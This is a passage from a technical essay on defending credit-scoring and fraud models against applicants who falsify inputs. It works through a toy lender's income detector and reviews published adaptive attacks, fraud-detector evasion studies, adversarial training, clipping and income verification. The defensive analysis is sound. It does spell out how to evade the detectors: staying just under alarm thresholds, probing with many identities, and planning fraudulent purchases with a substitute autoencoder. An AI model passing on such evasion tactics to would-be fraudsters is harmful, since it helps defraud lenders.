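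value of the detector = (highest u(x) without the last condition) − (highest u(x) with it)

The value is zero if the attacker's best record already scores below t, even if the detector would flag many other records. A detection rate measured on attacks that ignore the detector is a poor measure of this value, because an attacker whose first choice would be flagged can submit the next best record instead.

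Suppose the toy lender adds a detector that compares stated income with the applicant's occupation. The median income in this occupation is 42,000, and the logarithms of the incomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.30. The detector computes

s(x) = ln(stated income / 42,000) / 0.30

and raises an alarm at 2, which corresponds to an income of about 76,500. It flags roughly 2.3% of honest applicants. It easily catches the synthetic applicant who states an income of 100 million, with a score of almost 26.

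The applicant who earns 40,000 and wants to borrow just 20,000 over 36 months needs to state an income of only about 58,780. That is 1.12 standard deviations above the norm, so the detector lets it through at its original threshold. To catch this lie, the lender would have to lower the threshold to 1.12, which would also flag about 13% of honest applicants.

The detector helps more against an attacker who wants to borrow as much as possible. At 36 months, the scorer approves this applicant for a loan of up to 0.34 times the stated income, which is about 13,600 if the applicant states the true income. The detector limits the loan to about 26,000. Without it there would be no limit, because the applicant could state any income.

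| Alarm threshold | Highest income without an alarm | Honest applicants flagged | Largest approved loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 0% | No limit |
| 3.0 | 103,300 | 0.1% | 35,200 |
| 2.0 | 76,500 | 2.3% | 26,000 |
| 1.5 | 65,900 | 6.7% | 22,400 |
| 1.12 | 58,800 | 13.1% | 20,000 |
| 1.0 | 56,700 | 15.9% | 19,300 |

The loosest threshold, 3.0, provides most of the protection. It caps an otherwise unlimited loan at 35,200 and flags about one honest applicant in 740. Tightening the threshold to 2.0 lowers the cap by another 9,100 and flags another 2.1% of honest applicants. Tightening it further to 1.0 lowers the cap by only 6,700 more and flags another 13.6%.

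The limit also depends on fields the applicant can choose. A 60-month term lowers the instalments and raises the largest loan at a threshold of 2.0 from 26,000 to 38,900. If nobody checks the occupation, an applicant could claim one with a median income of 80,000 and the same spread, and the limit at 36 months would rise to about 49,600. Account deposits would be a safer comparison than a self-reported occupation.

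To test whether a detector still helps against an attacker who takes it into account, a tester can run an evolutionary search and add a domain constraint that inputs must not trigger the detector. This works even if the detector is an isolation forest.

### Detectors for images

Researchers first tried this kind of test on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Some were neural networks trained to recognise manipulated pictures, and others applied statistical tests to the picture or to the classifier's internal values.

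They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows the detector completely. The third knows its type and how its designers trained it, but not the finished detector or the exact training data.

Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers had believed, even against the first attacker. Against the second, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

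One detector for handwritten digits caught 98.5% of the manipulated pictures when the attacker didn't know about it, but an attacker who took it into account succeeded every time. Evading the detector increased the average change to a picture by about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26 in straight-line distance. On the photographs, the increase was under 5%.

The third attacker can train a substitute detector on similar data, attack it, and submit the results to the real one. Carlini and Wagner found that this worked too. They also warn that the most obvious way to combine the goals of fooling the classifier and avoiding the detector often makes a defence look much stronger than it is. If a tester's first adaptive attack fails, the reason may be that the attack was poorly formulated.

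Researchers responded to the criticism, and by 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then examined thirteen recent defences, some of them detectors, from three leading machine-learning conferences, and got past all thirteen. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

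The successful attacks used existing tools and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. A clean result from a standard testing package is therefore weak evidence that a lender's own combination of model and detector is secure.

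A single attack's success rate can understate how many applications are exploitable. Suppose one attack gets 30 of 100 rejected applications past both the model and the detector, and another gets 30 different ones past. Each attack has a success rate of 30%, but 60 of the applications are exploitable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and scoring each input by the attack that works best on it.

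An attacker can alter every pixel of an image, but a loan applicant has less freedom to change an application, so a detector for loan applications may not fail as badly as the image detectors did. The image results do show that a detector can catch most attacks that ignore it and still give no protection against an attacker who takes it into account.

### Why a robust detector is hard to build

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is only slightly easier than classification, even though a detector just has to flag that something is wrong.

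Take a system that can either classify an input or flag it. Call it robust on x at distance ε if it classifies x itself correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either flags it or still gives the right class. The theorem says that anyone who has such a system can construct a classifier that never flags anything, is robust at ε/2, and has an error rate under attack no higher than the system's. Given a possibly altered input y, the new classifier works as follows:

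1. Run the original system on y. If it doesn't flag y, return its answer.
2. If it flags y, search for any input within ε/2 of y that it doesn't flag, and return its answer for that input.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved x to y, a distance of at most ε/2. The search in step 2 always finds an unflagged input, because x itself is unflagged and within ε/2 of y. The search may find a different input w, but w is also within ε/2 of y, so it is within ε of x. The system flags or correctly classifies everything within ε of x, and it didn't flag w, so it classifies w correctly. The same reasoning covers step 1.

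Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes have the same property. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

The new classifier is impractical because the search in step 2 is intractable for most neural networks. Tramèr offers it as a check on claims about detectors. Researchers have worked for years on robust image classifiers with limited success, apparently more for lack of data than of computing power. The construction needs no extra data, so if a detector's claimed performance implies a classifier far better than any known, the claim is probably wrong.

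Of 14 published detectors, 12 failed this check. One claimed 75% accuracy against changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, but the best known classifier managed 30% at that size. The designers of most of the detectors had tested them only against fixed attacks. Accuracies that were proved mathematically rather than measured in tests agreed with the theory. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes up to a certain size, and a detector had 37% against changes up to twice that size.

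A lender can do the first part of this check with three error rates. The accuracy that a detector's designers are claiming under attack is at least

1 − (false-alarm rate + share of attacks missed + scoring model's ordinary error rate)

Subtracting rates of 5%, 20% and 20% from 100% leaves 55%. The lender would then ask whether any credit model is known to reach 55% at half the attack distance. This comparison is harder to make for credit models than for image models, where researchers have used the same few datasets for years.

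### Does the proof fit the costs of an application?

Tramèr measures attacks with a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The effort needed to change an application needn't have either property. For instance, raising a stated income takes more effort than lowering it.

The proof still works for a false income. The new classifier searches all records that someone could reach from y at a cost of up to ε/2. Going back from the false 60,000 to the true 40,000 is free, so the true record is among them. If costs also obey the triangle inequality, the rest of the argument is unchanged. A detector that resists inflated incomes is therefore nearly as hard to build as a scoring model that resists them.

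The argument doesn't hold for changes that nobody can undo, where detection can be easier than classification. Suppose all of a lender's reliable customers have a store card and no instalment loan on file, and all of its unreliable ones have an instalment loan and no store card. Anyone can add the missing item but nobody can erase one, so both groups can produce a file with both items. A detector that flags every such file is robust however much an applicant spends, because an unreliable customer can never produce a file that looks like a reliable one. A classifier that can't flag files has to put these in one class or the other, so it will be wrong about one of the groups.

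The example is artificial, since some honest customers would also have both items and trigger false alarms. But it suggests that detectors help more with features that build up over time, such as payment history, than with figures an applicant types into a form.

Costs can also violate the triangle inequality. If a lender tolerates overstatements of up to 10,000, someone who earns 40,000 can claim 50,000 at no cost, and someone who earns 50,000 can claim 60,000 at no cost. But claiming 60,000 may cost the first applicant 1,000. Tramèr mentions a similar gap for attacks that paste a patch onto an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the inequality either.

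A more basic problem is that a robust detector may not exist when the attacker can make large enough changes. One of the 14 detectors was claimed to resist changes larger than the average distance between a picture of a handwritten digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. Changes that large can turn a picture of one digit into a genuine picture of another, which a detector has no basis for flagging. The toy lender has the same problem, because the applicant's false record exactly matches an honest one.

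### Tests on financial tables

Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023), in *FRAUDability*, attacked anomaly detectors themselves. Their data covered about 3.2 million purchases on an e-commerce platform between 2010 and 2012. They kept the 6,405 customers with at least 30 purchases and simulated a thief who takes over an account and chooses the amount, product category and time of each fraudulent purchase.

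The main target was a one-class SVM. The thief knew the detector's features and model type but didn't have the detector itself or its training data, so the thief trained an autoencoder on data from other customers of the same platform and used it to plan purchases. The table shows the results for randomly chosen victims.

| How the thief chose purchases | Frauds undetected | Stolen per customer |
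|---|---|---|
| At random | 24% | €215 |
| By predicting the amount of the customer's next purchase | 36% | €245 |
| With the autoencoder, to delay detection | 93% | €2,532 |
| With the autoencoder, to maximise profit | 87% | €2,747 |

The detector caught about three in four frauds by a thief who ignored it, but only one in 14 by a thief who planned to stay undetected as long as possible. The second thief stole about twelve times as much.

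Doytshman and colleagues also trained a model to predict which accounts the detector protected worst. In data on 1,921 customers, a thief who used this model to pick victims got 38% of random purchases through instead of 24%, and stole €574 per customer instead of €215. Vulnerability correlated with the size of a customer's purchases, the time between them and how much the amounts varied. Fraud is probably harder to distinguish from normal purchases when a customer's spending is irregular. An average detection rate would hide these differences from the platform.

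The 93% figure needs some caution. Doytshman and colleagues say in one place that they tested the fraudulent purchases against the platform's detector, and in another that they used the thief's own autoencoder to determine which ones counted as undetected. If the second description is right, the figure overstates what would get past the real detector. Their results table also omits how many genuine purchases the detector flagged, so a stricter threshold might have caught more fraud without flagging too many genuine purchases. The thief's data also came from the same platform as the detector's, which makes imitation easier.

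The study has no scoring model behind the detector, so it covers only half of the toy lender's system. The latent-space attack from He and colleagues covers more, because it tries to flip a decision while staying close to normal data. It's only partly adaptive, since it doesn't use any particular detector's score. On the Adult census data, it got about twice as many altered records past both a neural network and the outlier test as ordinary PGD did.

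Even so, its success rate was less than half of what PGD achieved on unscreened records. An attack aimed at the outlier test itself might recover more of that loss, but this attack might recover less against a detector that didn't use the attack's own model of normal data.

In Carminati and colleagues' banking study, a random forest combined with an autoencoder caught more of the €2,500 payments than the random forest alone, but far fewer of the €15,000 ones. The attacker in these tests knew nothing about either detector, so the results don't show what someone who planned around the autoencoder could do.

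On credit data, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, built detection into the attacker's goal, but for poisoning instead of evasion. Their attacker adds false records to the training data of a linear model. One of their three datasets contains decisions from a Japanese credit company. The standard attack pushes its false records to the edge of the permitted range, where they do the most damage and where a very simple outlier detector finds them. Frederickson and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for unusual records:

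attacker's objective = damage to the model − φ × how unusual the record is

The weight φ controls the trade-off between how powerful the attack is and how hard it is to detect. The toy example has the same trade-off, since a larger false income supports a larger loan but gets a higher anomaly score.

Few published tests appear to involve an attacker who knows about both a credit model and its anomaly detector and tries to get past them together. The attacks on loan data in earlier sections target the scoring model. Cartella and colleagues steered theirs away from fields that human investigators check, but that isn't the same as avoiding an automatic detector. Itzhakev and colleagues and Devos and colleagues measure detection on tabular data, but none of the data is financial and the attackers don't plan around the detector. The gap may reflect the state of the whole subject, since Niewzwaag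 and colleagues still describe deliberate manipulation of inputs as an under-addressed part of robustness in credit scoring in 2026. For now, a lender has to infer how its detector would perform from results on images, online purchases and census records, or run the test itself.

### What a detector costs the attacker

These results assume that the attacker knows a good deal, can experiment freely and pays nothing for failure. Lenders can make all three untrue.

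#### Hidden thresholds

Suppose the toy lender keeps its threshold of 2.0 secret, and a fraudster who never intends to repay thinks 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0 are equally likely. A flagged application gets no loan. Stating the highest income that passes at 2.0 would support a loan of 26,000, but the fraudster sees only a 50% chance of passing, so the expected loan is 13,000. An income low enough to pass at 1.0 supports a loan of only 19,300, but it is certain to pass, so it is the better choice. Secrecy alone therefore reduces the loan by about a quarter without adding false alarms.

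Frederickson and colleagues model the attacker's caution in the same way. Their attacker chooses a limit below the threshold they expect the defender to use. But the fraudster in the example still lies and gets a loan. Keeping the detector's design secret helps less than keeping the threshold secret if an attacker can train a good substitute, as Carlini and Wagner's third attacker did.

#### Limits on repeated applications

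An attacker can learn a secret threshold by trial and error. In payment fraud, Lunghi and colleagues describe fraudsters who compromise multiple cards and use them to test which transactions a detector accepts. The fraudsters lose some of these cards when the card company blocks them, but with enough cards they may still get past a detector that isn't state of the art.

A lender that limits how often someone can apply would stop query attacks but not transfer attacks. The limit works only if the lender can tell that several applications come from the same person, and synthetic identities are designed to hide this. If each application has a 5% chance of getting through and the outcomes are independent, someone with 20 identities has a 64% chance of getting at least one loan. But building 20 credible identities takes time and money, which any estimate of the attacker's costs should include.

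The payments news site PYMNTS claims that fraudsters now engineer synthetic borrowers to look like statistically perfect consumers, while lenders' fraud models are designed to detect anomalies. PYMNTS asserts this without measuring it, but most detectors would indeed give such a borrower a low anomaly score. However, a record can also be suspiciously close to average. If 40 independent features each follow a bell curve, an honest applicant's squared distance from the average is typically about 40 squared standard deviations and hardly ever falls below 15. A lender could flag records that are implausibly close to average, at least until fraudsters learned to add some variation.

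#### Human review

If a flag leads only to a request for a payslip, the lender can tolerate more false alarms and so use a lower threshold. For 100,000 honest applicants in the toy occupation, lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.12 adds about 10,900 checks, which cost 543,000 at 50 each.

Whether the new threshold pays for itself depends on whether the fraudsters adapt. If they keep stating 76,500, it catches them all and saves 26,000 per fraudster, so 21 fraudsters are enough to cover the cost. If they adapt, they state just under 58,800 and borrow 20,000 instead of 26,000. The lender then saves only 6,000 per fraudster and needs 90 of them to break even. A lender that evaluates its detector on last year's frauds will overestimate the savings because it ignores this adaptation.

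Doytshman and colleagues suggest concentrating human review, extra authentication and lower thresholds on the accounts that are easiest to exploit, and running several detectors at once. This would direct effort to where the detector is weakest, but customers with irregular habits would face more of the checks. An attacker who can imitate one detector may also be able to imitate several if they were all trained on the same data.

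#### A limit on what a lie can earn

The strongest argument for the toy detector is that it makes other checks more effective. Suppose the lender also verifies some incomes, whether or not the detector has flagged them, and catches a share q of all lies. Supporting a false income costs the fraudster 1,000 whatever its size, and a caught fraudster loses the loan but suffers no other penalty. The fraudster can always borrow 13,600 with the true income, so lying pays only if

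(1 − q) × (largest loan with a false income) − 1,000 > 13,600

With the alarm at 2.0, the largest loan is 26,000, and lying stops paying once the lender catches about 44% of lies. With the alarm at 1.12, catching about 27% is enough. Without a detector, no catch rate below 100% would be enough, because the fraudster could offset a higher risk of being caught by asking for a larger loan.

This deters the applicant from lying about income, but the same person can still commit fraud by stating the true income, borrowing 13,600 and never repaying. That application contains nothing false for a detector to find.

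## How do other defences compare with a detector?

A detector is meant to catch altered applications without changing the scoring model. A lender can also retrain the model to score altered applications correctly, limit the values that reach it, or check the facts so that the applicant can't alter them.

### Training on the worst valid change

Ordinary training chooses the model's settings θ to minimise the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has altered each record:

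minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ the largest loss(f_θ(x′), y) for any x′ in B(x) ]

Here y is the true outcome and B(x) is the set of feasible records the attacker can reach from x within the budget. Finding the exact maximum is usually impractical, so the lender runs an attack instead:

1. Attack a share of the training records, using the current model.
2. Add the altered records to the training data with their original labels.
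3. Update the model and return to step 1.

The strength of the attack in step 1 limits how robust the trained model can be. Because step 2 keeps the original labels, an attack that lowers the requested loan to a safer amount teaches the model to reject people who would repay.

Suppose the toy lender wants to withstand income overstatements of up to 47%, which covers the lie from 40,000 to 58,780. The scorer uses only r and the number of delinquencies, so the lender has to lower the limit on r for an applicant with one delinquency from 0.136 to 0.092. An honest applicant with one delinquency who earns 40,000 could then borrow about 9,260 over 36 months instead of 13,600. A real model has more features and can rely more on those the applicant can't change, so the same protection may reduce honest applicants' loans much less.

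### The bank's retrained forest

Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the Luxembourg bank's random forest on 4,000 of the valid adversarial examples their evolutionary search had found, labelled as rejections. They then ran the search again from 4,000 rejected requests they had not used before. Its success rate fell from 8.45% before the retraining to zero. With no successes in 4,000 attempts, the true success rate of this attack against the retrained model is very probably below 0.1%.

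A different attack might still work. The training examples came from the few hundred requests on which the search had succeeded, by pushing the overdraft to the system's maximum and keeping it there. The forest may have learned little more than to reject that pattern. Because the search still rewards large overdrafts, it would keep returning to the maximum and failing, even if requests for 5,000 got through. To test for this weakness, the bank would have to cap the amount, change the weights in the fitness function or use another algorithm. Ghamizi and colleagues claim protection only against "the very same attack".

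They also give no accuracy figure for the retrained forest, so we don't know how many honest customers it rejects. During testing, they ran it alongside the original forest and treated a request as a likely attack if the original approved it and the retrained one rejected it. Otherwise, they advised following the original. The retrained forest is itself a detector when used this way, and its false-alarm rate is unknown.

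### Training on one attack and testing on another

Niewzwaag and colleagues tested whether training a model against one attack also protects it against others. They used about 396,000 Lending Club loans and three kinds of model: logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, which is a neural network that learns which features to use together. They trained each model separately on six datasets and tested each version on five, giving 90 combinations. One training set contained only unaltered loans. In each of the others, 20% of the loans had been altered by FGSM, PGD, DeepFool (which looks for the smallest change that crosses the threshold), random noise or a mixture of all four.

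The table gives the transformer's AUC for ranking defaulted loans as riskier than repaid ones.

| Trained on | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Noise | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered loans | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.864 | 0.856 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.858 | 0.894 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.861 | 0.911 |
| Noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.879 | 0.853 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.864 | 0.907 |
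| Mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.875 | 0.917 |

Training on FGSM protects against PGD, and training on PGD protects against FGSM, but neither helps against noise. One likely reason is that the gradient attacks change four numerical features, such as income and the use of revolving credit, while the noise can also change the loan's purpose and the applicant's ZIP code. The noise also damages the records of good borrowers, so it resembles data errors more than lies by applicants.

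The scores of 0.98 are too high to reflect performance against a competent attacker. Such an attacker can always leave a record unchanged, so a model can't score higher against one than it does on unaltered loans, where the FGSM-trained transformer scored 0.901. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift features by a fixed amount, which the trained model learns to recognise. The gradient attacks seem to have altered only defaulted loans, since the share of good loans approved didn't change, so the shift itself identified a default. The FGSM-trained transformer flagged 94% of the altered defaults but only 68% of the unaltered ones, so the attack made defaulters more likely to be caught.

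A more cautious comparison uses each model's worst result from the five tests. The next table shows the percentage of defaulted loans each model flagged on its worst test, followed by the percentage of good loans it rejected when the data was unaltered.

| Trained on | Logistic regression | Neural network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered loans | 56.2 / 16.1 | 69.7 / 17.5 | 50.5 / 16.0 |
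| FGSM | 68.7 / 14.0 | 62.9 / 11.2 | 64.6 / 11.4 |
| PGD | 72.2 / 16.5 | 68.8 / 13.5 | 71.6 / 15.1 |
| Noise | 59.9 / 15.8 | 66.5 / 16.6 | 46.7 / 13.9 |
| DeepFool | 74.1 / 17.4 | 76.0 / 19.0 | 70.6 / 13.7 |
| Mixture | 72.2 / 16.2 | 69.6 / 13.8 | 72.8 / 15.7 |

Mixed training greatly helped the transformer and the logistic regression, and neither rejected noticeably more good borrowers. The neural network caught no more defaults on its worst test than before, though it rejected fewer good loans. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend mixed training when a lender doesn't know which attack to expect, and they found the same order of results on loans from another lending platform, Prosper. Mixed training looks like a sensible standard choice, but DeepFool training caught more defaults on two of the three models.

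### What robustness costs good borrowers

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy compared ordinary and adversarial training on five neural networks, with and without extra records from synthetic data generators. They attacked each network with CAA, the combined gradient and evolutionary attack. For Lending Club, the table shows the percentage of defaulted loans a network still flagged under attack, then the percentage of repaid loans it flagged when not under attack. The second percentage is calculated from the accuracy and recall in their results. Among the generators, TVAE is a VAE for tables and CTGAN is a GAN.

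| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with TVAE data | Adversarial with CTGAN data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8 / 38 | 70 / 45 | 67 / 40 | 79 / 54 |
| RLN | 0 / 37 | 63 / 39 | 64 / 38 | 54 / 46 |
| VIME | 2 / 36 | 10 / 35 | 66 / 39 | 77 / 53 |
| STG | 54 / 36 | 12 / 6 | 68 / 39 | 81 / 58 |
| TabNet | 0 / 35 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

A network can score well under attack by rejecting too many applicants. TabNet approved everyone after adversarial training, but with data from a different generator, GOGGLE, it rejected everyone and so scored 100% under attack. Three of the networks that scored highly with CTGAN data had a milder form of the same problem, flagging more than half of the borrowers who repaid.

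The TVAE results are the most encouraging for a lender. Four networks flagged about two-thirds of defaulted loans under attack, and the share of good borrowers they flagged was only one to three percentage points higher than with ordinary training. The synthetic records alone do not explain this, since with ordinary training no generator got TabTransformer, RLN or VIME to flag more than about 10% of defaulted loans under attack. However, each combination seems to have been trained only once, so another run might favour a different generator. Simonetto and colleagues also list the lack of attacks tailored to each defence as a limitation.

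Their undefended networks had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.72 on Lending Club loans, compared with 0.90 in the peer-to-peer study. Niewzwaag and colleagues kept ZIP codes, while Simonetto and colleagues dropped details such as the address. A gap that large suggests some feature in the peer-to-peer data reveals the outcome. If the gradient attacks couldn't change that feature, the models would look more robust than a working lender's models would be.

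Attacks that respect domain constraints are slow to generate, so a lender may want to train its model on impossible records, which are faster to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this approach on text classification, botnet detection and malware detection in *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Depending on the task, training on unrealistic examples either protected a model as well as training on realistic ones or helped only a little. None of the tasks was financial, so a lender that trains this way should still test its model with feasible attacks.

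### Clipping extreme values

Zeng and colleagues compared defences in *FraudBench*. The table gives the PR-AUC under the gradient attack CAPGD. Except on CCFD, constraints were repaired and immutable features were frozen (Protocol C2). The ensemble averages the fraud probabilities of three models, so it is a different model rather than a defence for the same network.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Extreme values clipped | Ensemble |
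|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

On Lending Club, adversarial training restored the network's score under attack to 0.308, the undefended network's score without an attack. This is a favourable case because Zeng and colleagues trained and tested with the same type of attack and the same budget. Their defence table also omits the trained network's score on unaltered loans, so any loss of performance on those loans is unknown.

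Clipping did not help on Lending Club and lowered the score on the other datasets. It replaces any number more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit. The attack moved each number by at most 0.1 standard deviations, so it rarely took a value past the limit. If unusually large payments are more often fraudulent, clipping can also erase evidence of fraud, which may explain the lower score on Sparkov.

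These results are only indirectly relevant to anomaly detection, because clipping does not hold any record back. Suppose the toy lender's applicants earn 45,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 15,000. Clipping would reduce a stated income of 100 million to 90,000, and the scorer would approve the 20,000 loan with p = 0.159, whereas a detector would have flagged the application.

### Budgets in money and changes to raw data

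The training budgets described so far are distances, which match an attacker's incentives poorly. Kireev and colleagues propose training with the same cost and utility limits they use for attacks. In the earlier example, where a lie paid on a loan of 20,000 but not on one of 1,000, training under a utility limit would prepare the model for false incomes on the larger loan but not on the smaller one. This avoids losing accuracy to defend against lies that nobody would tell.

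Fraud models raise a further difficulty, because attackers act on transactions and the model's inputs are totals and averages. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023), from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describes a method that alters the raw fields of a fraudulent transaction, such as its amount, time or card, and then updates the features computed from them. Some updates are exact. If a card has spent 1,200 in the past hour and the current payment falls from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. Moving a payment in time can change which other payments count towards an average. Recalculating that average for every trial would take too long, so the method estimates the change with a look-up table for busy merchants and a regression model for features based on few transactions.

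Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts and gave each change a fraudster might make to a payment a cost, on a scale where making every change costs 100. Faking a network address costs 3, changing the amount costs up to 26, and switching to a new stolen card costs 49. They trained and tested decision-tree models on about 34 million online card payments and measured performance only at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. Adversarial training prevented a performance loss of about 30% under moderate attacks. The model without adversarial training did no better than guessing under the most aggressive attacks.

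The models trained on attacks performed 4% to 7% worse on unaltered payments, and those trained on the strongest attacks lost the most. A model trained only on cheap changes resisted small attacks better than models trained on expensive ones, so training against a larger attack budget does not always make a model safer. Melo and colleagues call their costs illustrative, and their data are private.

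Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, need a different approach because lenders don't retrain them. They are pretrained on many tables, and a lender supplies its own labelled loans as context. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) finds that small changes to an application can mislead these models too. Its defence gradually replaces records in the context with adversarial ones, without changing the model's weights, and it improved robustness on several benchmarks.

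### Checking the facts

Verification makes a mutable feature immutable. If the lender checks income reliably, the toy applicant can use only the true income of 40,000, and the largest 36-month loan returns to about 13,600. The applicant can still borrow about 20,300 over 60 months, but the lender offers that contract to honest applicants too.

How hard it is to change a verified feature depends on the evidence used to verify it. An applicant who can forge a payslip can still change the income, though with more effort. Figures that come straight from an employer or a tax office are harder to influence. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend checking against external sources, especially for features that strongly affect the score. Even when income is verified, the applicant can still change the amount, term or stated purpose of the loan.

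At 50 per check, full verification of 100,000 honest applicants costs 5 million. A detector with its alarm threshold at 2.0 sends about 2,300 of them for a check, which costs 114,000. But the detector lets a fraudster who earns 40,000 borrow up to 26,000, which is 12,400 more than full verification allows. Full verification is therefore worth the extra money only if at least about 390 such fraudsters apply alongside the 100,000 honest applicants.

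Combining the detector with random checks is cheaper. With the alarm threshold at 2.0, lying is no longer profitable once the lender catches 44% of lies, so the lender could check every flagged application and a random 44% of the rest. If the checks never fail, this costs about 2.3 million. With the threshold at 1.12, random checks on 27% are enough, and the total falls to about 1.8 million because doing fewer random checks saves more than checking the extra flagged applications costs.

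Besides costing money, income checks may drive away good customers if a lender promises an answer within minutes but the check takes days. Self-employed people and those with several small jobs may also struggle to prove genuine income.

### One lie under each defence

The next table applies each defence to the toy applicant who earns 40,000 but claims to earn more. The hardened model withstands overstatements of up to 47%.

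| Defence | Largest 36-month loan | Effect on honest applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, alarm at 2.0 | 26,000 | 2.3% face a check |
| Detector, alarm at 1.12 | 20,000 | 13.1% face a check |
| Hardened model | 13,600 with a 47% lie, no limit with a larger one | Those with one delinquency can borrow 32% less |
| Income clipped at 90,000 | 30,600 | Income above 90,000 earns no extra credit |
| Income verified | 13,600 | Everyone faces a check |

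The detector stops large lies but misses small ones, while the hardened model withstands lies within its training budget and may fail beyond it. To cover every lie that gets past the detector's alarm at 2.0, the lender would have to train the model against overstatements of 91%, which would cut the honest applicant's loan from 13,600 to about 7,100. The *TabularBench* results suggest that the reduction would be far smaller for a model with more features.

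Simonetto and colleagues describe adversarial training as the only reliable defence against evasion, because attackers who knew about the other defences got past them. They base this judgement mainly on research outside finance, and it covers changes to models, not checks on facts. None of the training studies above tests an anomaly detector on the same loans, so the size of any advantage over a detector in lending is unknown.

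A detector also does not change the scoring model's accuracy, and its mistakes are easier to correct. If it flags an honest applicant, the applicant can produce a payslip and get the loan. The lender has no reason to ask for a payslip when a hardened model rejects an honest applicant, because that rejection looks like any other.
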